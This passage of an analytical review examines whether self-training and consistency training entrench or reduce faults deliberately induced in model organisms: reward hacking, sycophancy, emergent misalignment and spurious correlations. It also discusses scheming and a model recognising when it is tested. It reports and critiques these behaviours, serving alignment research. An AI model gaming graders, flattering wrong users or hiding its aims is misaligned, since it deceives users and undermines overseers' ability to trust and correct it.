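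Starting from a base model, as Self-Align and ICM do, avoids most, but perhaps not all, of this problem. Barbero and colleagues point out that developers increasingly include alignment data in earlier stages of training, so a base model may already have been trained on examples of how an assistant should answer. Outsiders can search for copies only when the developer has published the data.

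## Does self-training reduce or entrench misaligned behaviour?

A model's faults carry over into the training data it writes. If an assistant tends to agree with whatever its user believes, many of its pseudo-labels will do the same. Training on them could strengthen the habit, or weaken it, for instance if the selection step discards those answers. Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested which of these happens in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They use "consistency training" for any method that, without labelled answers, encourages a model to give similar outputs across related inputs or repeated samples. This includes majority voting, confidence-based selection and self-judging.

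### Four induced faults

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a known fault so they can study it. Africa and Mani's set of 108 comes from seven open models. Five have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and each was trained to show four faults, with five random seeds per fault. The other two are 70-billion-parameter Llama models, with one seed per fault.

| Fault | What the model does | Training that induces it | Average rate before self-training, % |
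|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task | About 1,000 examples of low-stakes cheating | 76.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | Misbehaves broadly after training on narrow bad examples | 3,000 examples of risky financial advice | 18.0 |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user when the user is wrong | About 20 arithmetic problems | 77.6 |
| Spurious correlation | Relies on a cue that only happened to match the right answer | Restaurant reviews in which "ambiance" goes with a good rating | 40.3 |

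Emergent misalignment is when a small amount of extra training on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with security holes, makes a well-behaved model misbehave in many other ways. Owain Evans, who studies it, explained to 80,000 Hours that this can happen. The test here asks the model 56 open questions that have little to do with finance, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and GPT-4o rates the answers.

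The sycophancy examples look harmless because the user proposes a correct greatest common divisor and the model confirms it. But the model learns to confirm whatever the user proposes, and the test uses wrong proposals. The test for spurious correlations reverses the link between "ambiance" and the rating, so the cue leads the model to wrong answers, much as the professor's opinion did with the truth probes.

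### Three phases

To test reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the researchers fine-tune the model in phase 1 on examples of cheating until it cheats about 76% of the time. In phase 2, the model answers 500 new prompts three times each, and for each prompt a script keeps the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. In phase 3, the researchers fine-tune the cheating model on those 500 answers and measure its cheating rate again. The result is the change in that rate from phase 1 to phase 3.

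This selection rule is called Self-Confidence. Four other methods change only how phase 2 produces its labels:

- Diverse-Decoding generates three answers with different decoding procedures, and a separate 1.5-billion-parameter ranking model picks one.
- Multi-View Consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with what the model answers when told to reason step by step or to reply in a structured data format. GPT-4o-mini judges the agreement.
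- Self-Refinement has the model draft an answer and then improve it.
- Self-Rewarding has the model write one answer and score it from 0 to 5. Training uses the answer with the score attached.

Diverse-Decoding and Multi-View Consistency rely on another model, so they aren't strictly self-alignment. Self-Rewarding differs a good deal from the method of Yuan and colleagues because it neither chooses between answers nor trains on preference pairs.

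### When selection amplifies a fault

Africa and Mani also prove when picking the highest-scoring answer should make a fault more common. For a given prompt $x$, let $S(Y)$ be the score of an answer $Y$, and let $M(Y)$ be 1 if the answer is misaligned and 0 if it isn't. The probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned is

$$\eta(s) = P\big(M(Y) = 1 \mid S(Y) = s,\ x\big)$$

Suppose the model draws $k$ independent answers and a script keeps the one with the highest score. If $\eta(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a single random answer, and drawing more candidates never lowers that probability. If $\eta(s)$ never rises, selection has the opposite effect. This is because the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, so selection favours whatever traits accompany high scores.

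With three candidates, each misaligned with probability 0.3, a score that always prefers misaligned answers picks one whenever at least one is available:

$$1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$$

Suppose a model samples three candidate answers, each independently misaligned with probability 0.3, and a score is used to pick one. A score that always avoids misaligned answers picks one only when all three are misaligned, which has probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. If the score is unrelated to misalignment, the probability stays at 0.3. With 16 candidates, a score that always prefers misaligned answers would pick one 99.7% of the time.

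A weaker preference has a much smaller effect. Suppose a judge gives a high mark to 60% of misaligned answers and 40% of aligned ones, and a low mark to the rest. An answer is then misaligned with probability 0.39 if it has a high mark and 0.22 if it has a low one. Choosing among three candidates raises the rate of misaligned answers only from 0.30 to 0.36.

The paper's heading for this result uses "iff" (if and only if), but the proof covers only the "if" direction. Selection could also amplify a fault when $\eta(s)$ goes up and down. More importantly, the result describes only the answers that enter the training set. Only an experiment can show how a model behaves on new prompts after training on those answers.

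### Which faults rose and which fell

The table covers the five smaller models. Each cell gives the percentage of runs in which the fault became less common, followed by the average change in percentage points. The last row is a comparison that used no selection and included four of the five models.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
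| Self-Confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse-Decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-View Consistency | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-Refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-Rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
| Unselected outputs | 70% (−7.1) | 80% (−0.8) | 40% (+1.2) | 30% (−0.7) |

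The five methods lowered sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs. The two best methods for reward hacking lowered it in 80% of runs, but the other three did so less than half the time, so the overall fall in reward hacking of about nine points comes mostly from Diverse-Decoding. That method's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points. Emergent misalignment fell more often than it rose, but by less than two points on average. Spurious correlations showed no clear trend.

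Sycophancy fell in 24% of runs, but that doesn't mean it rose in the other 76%. The 76% includes any run where sycophancy didn't change, and some of the models were probably so sycophantic to begin with that the rate had little room to rise.

The size of the increase also depends heavily on one model. Averaged over the five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 in its instruction-tuned version. The average across all five models was only about 4 points. If these figures come from the same runs, the other three models changed by about 0.3 points on average. There is fairly strong evidence that self-training rarely removes sycophancy, but the evidence for a large increase comes mainly from one base model.

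At 70 billion parameters, some of the results reversed. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2. Spurious correlations fell in nine, and sycophancy rose by 8.2 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out reward hacking more coherently, so it survives the process. Ten runs per fault, all from two closely related models, can't establish a trend with size, but they show that results from an 8B model may not hold for a 70B one.

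Self-training also affected behaviour outside the four tests. On StrongREJECT, which tests compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 (lower is safer), and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The near-perfect starting average is odd because researchers had just trained these models to misbehave. The models' answers may have been too poor to count as harmful help, and self-training may have made them more usable.

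### Training on unselected outputs

Greedy self-training, in the last row of the results table, uses no scoring or filtering. The faulty model writes one answer to each prompt, taking the most probable token at every step, and then trains on all of these answers. This lowered reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, which matches or beats most of the other methods. Only Diverse-Decoding and Self-Refinement reduced reward hacking by more on average. Greedy self-training should have done much less if the other methods reduced faults by picking better answers.

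Direct measurements of $\eta(s)$ support the same conclusion. In most cases, the rate of misalignment differed by less than 10 percentage points between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. For Diverse-Decoding on the instruction-tuned 70B model, for example, it ranged from 47% to 56%. Selection can't change the rate much when scores are so weakly related to misalignment, as the calculation with the weak judge shows.

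Africa and Mani then tested reward hacking on Llama-3.1-8B with 1 to 16 candidates. Using more candidates brought no steady benefit. Self-Rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22.0% with one candidate and not at all with eight, while Diverse-Decoding reduced it by 14.6% with one and raised it by 9.8% with two. These percentages seem to be relative changes, because the starting rate was 22.78%, which is what 41 hacked responses out of 180 would give, and nearly all the reported changes are multiples of 1/41. If so, the gap between 22.0% and zero would amount to only nine of the 180 responses.

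The researchers conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training data. The labels as a whole differ from what the model would ordinarily write, even when nobody chooses between candidates. They define the size of the shift as

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the faulty model's distribution over answers and $Q$ is the distribution of the labels. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Greedy answers, for instance, leave out all the less likely things the model might have written.

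This explanation fits the results, but the experiments support it mostly by ruling out selection. They don't show that a larger shift produces a larger change in the fault, and a shift alone doesn't determine whether the fault goes up or down. The experiments also lack a comparison with fine-tuning on text unrelated to the fault. The researchers had induced each fault with a short round of fine-tuning, so almost any further training might partly undo it.

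In one experiment, the researchers replaced half the labels with ones from the original 8B model, and reward hacking fell by 39.0% instead of 19.5%. The larger fall is unsurprising, because that model never had the induced fault. But replacing half the labels with ones from the instruction-tuned 70B model shrank the fall from 24.9% to 2.4%, and the researchers can only guess why. The two results without replaced labels, 19.5% and 24.9%, should describe the same condition, so differences of about five points may be noise.

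### Does selection cause the rise in sycophancy?

Greedy self-training left average sycophancy almost unchanged, while four of the five methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that scoring and selection caused the rise. The evidence for this is weaker than for their conclusion about suppression. Greedy self-training lowered sycophancy only slightly more often than the others did, in 30% of runs compared with 24% for Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding. When the researchers compared matching runs, only Multi-View Consistency was significantly worse than greedy self-training at the 5% level. The two largest increases came from Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding, which revise or score a single answer, so the result about picking the highest-scoring candidate doesn't apply to them.

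A test with an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gives the claim somewhat more support. When the reward model picked the best of several answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was just 1.5 points. Self-preference can't explain the increase, because the reward model was scoring another model's answers.

The researchers' broader explanation is that some faults are coherent and others brittle. A sycophantic model can use the same strategy, agreeing with the user, in every conversation, so its answers look alike and consistency training reinforces them. Reward hacking takes many forms, which makes it easier to disrupt. To test this, they compared the labels that 8B and 70B models wrote for the same prompts and found that the labels diverged roughly ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

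The comparison isn't entirely fair. The reward hacking tasks range from coding to choosing a grader, while the sycophancy tasks are all about greatest common divisors, so we should expect more variety in the former. The labels also came from two different models, so they are weak evidence of how stable a fault is within one model. It is also unclear in advance which faults count as brittle. The paper first describes emergent misalignment as coherent, broad misbehaviour, then lists it among the brittle failures after finding that it tended to fall.

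### The case for training towards consistency

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency on purpose. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, and some faults are invisible that way. A sycophantic answer may look reasonable until one sees that the model gave a different answer to a user with a different opinion. They describe this as a failure of invariance, meaning that the output changes when an irrelevant part of the input does. Their consistency function for two prompts and two answers is

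$$\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2) = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)\big] - 1$$

For sycophancy, $R$ is true when the two prompts contain the same question but reveal different user preferences, and $S$ is true when the answers have the same meaning. The function returns 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one.

Consistency alone can't distinguish a model that resists a user's mistake from one that always makes that mistake. Suppose one prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7, and another adds that the user thinks it is 14. A model that answers 7 and then 14 scores −1. A model that gives the same answer both times scores 0, whether that answer is 7 or 14.

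Pres and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend combining the two kinds of training, for example by maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary objective based on correct data or an outside reward, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency. With enough arithmetic in the correct data, answering 14 both times would no longer be among the best solutions. Their proposal therefore still needs outside information, but it might need less of it, because checking whether two answers agree is often easier than writing the right one.

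They also consider the risk that a model will satisfy the function by being overcautious, or become rigid where it should adapt to the user. A more speculative objection is that strong pressure for consistency could give a model a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee and might report an intention to deceive. The experiments on model organisms don't test this, because none of the four faults involves deception of that kind.

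### What happens when the clean answer is already faulty

The remaining two of the seven methods train directly for the kind of invariance Pres and colleagues describe. Both start from a clean prompt and a version with a misleading cue added, such as the user's wrong answer. Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it does to the clean one. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts.

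| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 95% (−48.5) | 100% (−55.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% (−17.5) | 95% (−17.2) |
| Spurious correlation | 70% (−13.2) | 30% (+9.5) |
| Sycophancy | 35% (+10.0) | 10% (+18.8) |

The results in the first two rows, which look like the best in the study, may only reflect a loss of general ability. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the models averaged 26% with BCT and 28% with ACT, compared with about 52% for the other methods. A model that can hardly answer questions would also struggle to cheat on them. The paper's breakdown of MMLU scores by model doesn't match its breakdown by method, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

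The rise in sycophancy contradicts earlier work, in which ACT and BCT reduced it. Africa and Mani point out that the earlier researchers started from ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly sound. Their own model organisms were already sycophantic, so the clean answers could be sycophantic too, and training could pass this on. The warning is sensible in general but fits their own example poorly, because the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor and mentions no opinion for the model to agree with. Damage to the model's arithmetic could also explain the rise, because a model that can't work out the answer can't correct the user.

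Results from other starting points are more encouraging. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, a follow-up that David Africa supervised, reports that consistency training reduces both sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks, including when it targets other parts of the network. According to *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, a summary of that work, BCT worked well against attacks that use examples to give the model a bad persona, but methods that match internal representations either failed against these attacks or also suppressed harmless behaviour.

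Gautam and Shah describe another success in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, developers instruct a model to misbehave while it trains on bad examples, so that it behaves better without the instruction. Some of the misbehaviour can still return under certain prompts. After consistency training, their models misbehaved 11% to 17% of the time when given a prompt to behave maliciously. Before any of this training, the models averaged 60% under the same prompt.

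In that case, the model behaves well under ordinary prompts and misbehaves only under special ones, so there is good behaviour to copy. The argument of Pres and colleagues is strongest here. A developer who wants to rely on it first has to check the model's ordinary behaviour against an outside standard.

### How much induced faults reveal

Model organisms make these experiments possible because the researchers know what the fault is and can measure it before and after. But these models may be easier to change than models whose faults developed over a long period of training. About 20 arithmetic problems were enough to induce the sycophancy. Africa and Mani also left out runs that failed to induce the fault, and dropped a fifth fault because fewer than 20% of attempts induced it. The results therefore cover only faults that are easy to create.

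Narrow training of this kind can leave unusual marks inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such marks by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Some of its 33 model organisms were trained on risky financial advice, the same kind of data that Africa and Mani used. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results from such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them, and recommends checking how natural an organism's activations and reasoning look. These results concern models' internals, so they don't prove that the models' response to self-training is also unnatural, but they are a reason to repeat the experiments with faults induced in other ways.

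Sycophancy shows why the origin of a fault could matter. In the Llama comparison, the instruction-tuned model hardly changed, and Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF protects against the increase. They recommend using RLHF or other supervised training to address sycophancy before consistency training. But as Pres and colleagues note, training on human preferences can itself make models sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for this reason. RLHF's protection against sycophancy learned from 20 arithmetic problems may therefore not extend to sycophancy learned from human raters.

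Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. They expect scheming to be a coherent fault, which on their account would make it more likely to survive or grow. They did not test ICM either. AISI's research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, lists as an open question whether ICM could train away misalignment in a model that starts out adversarial.
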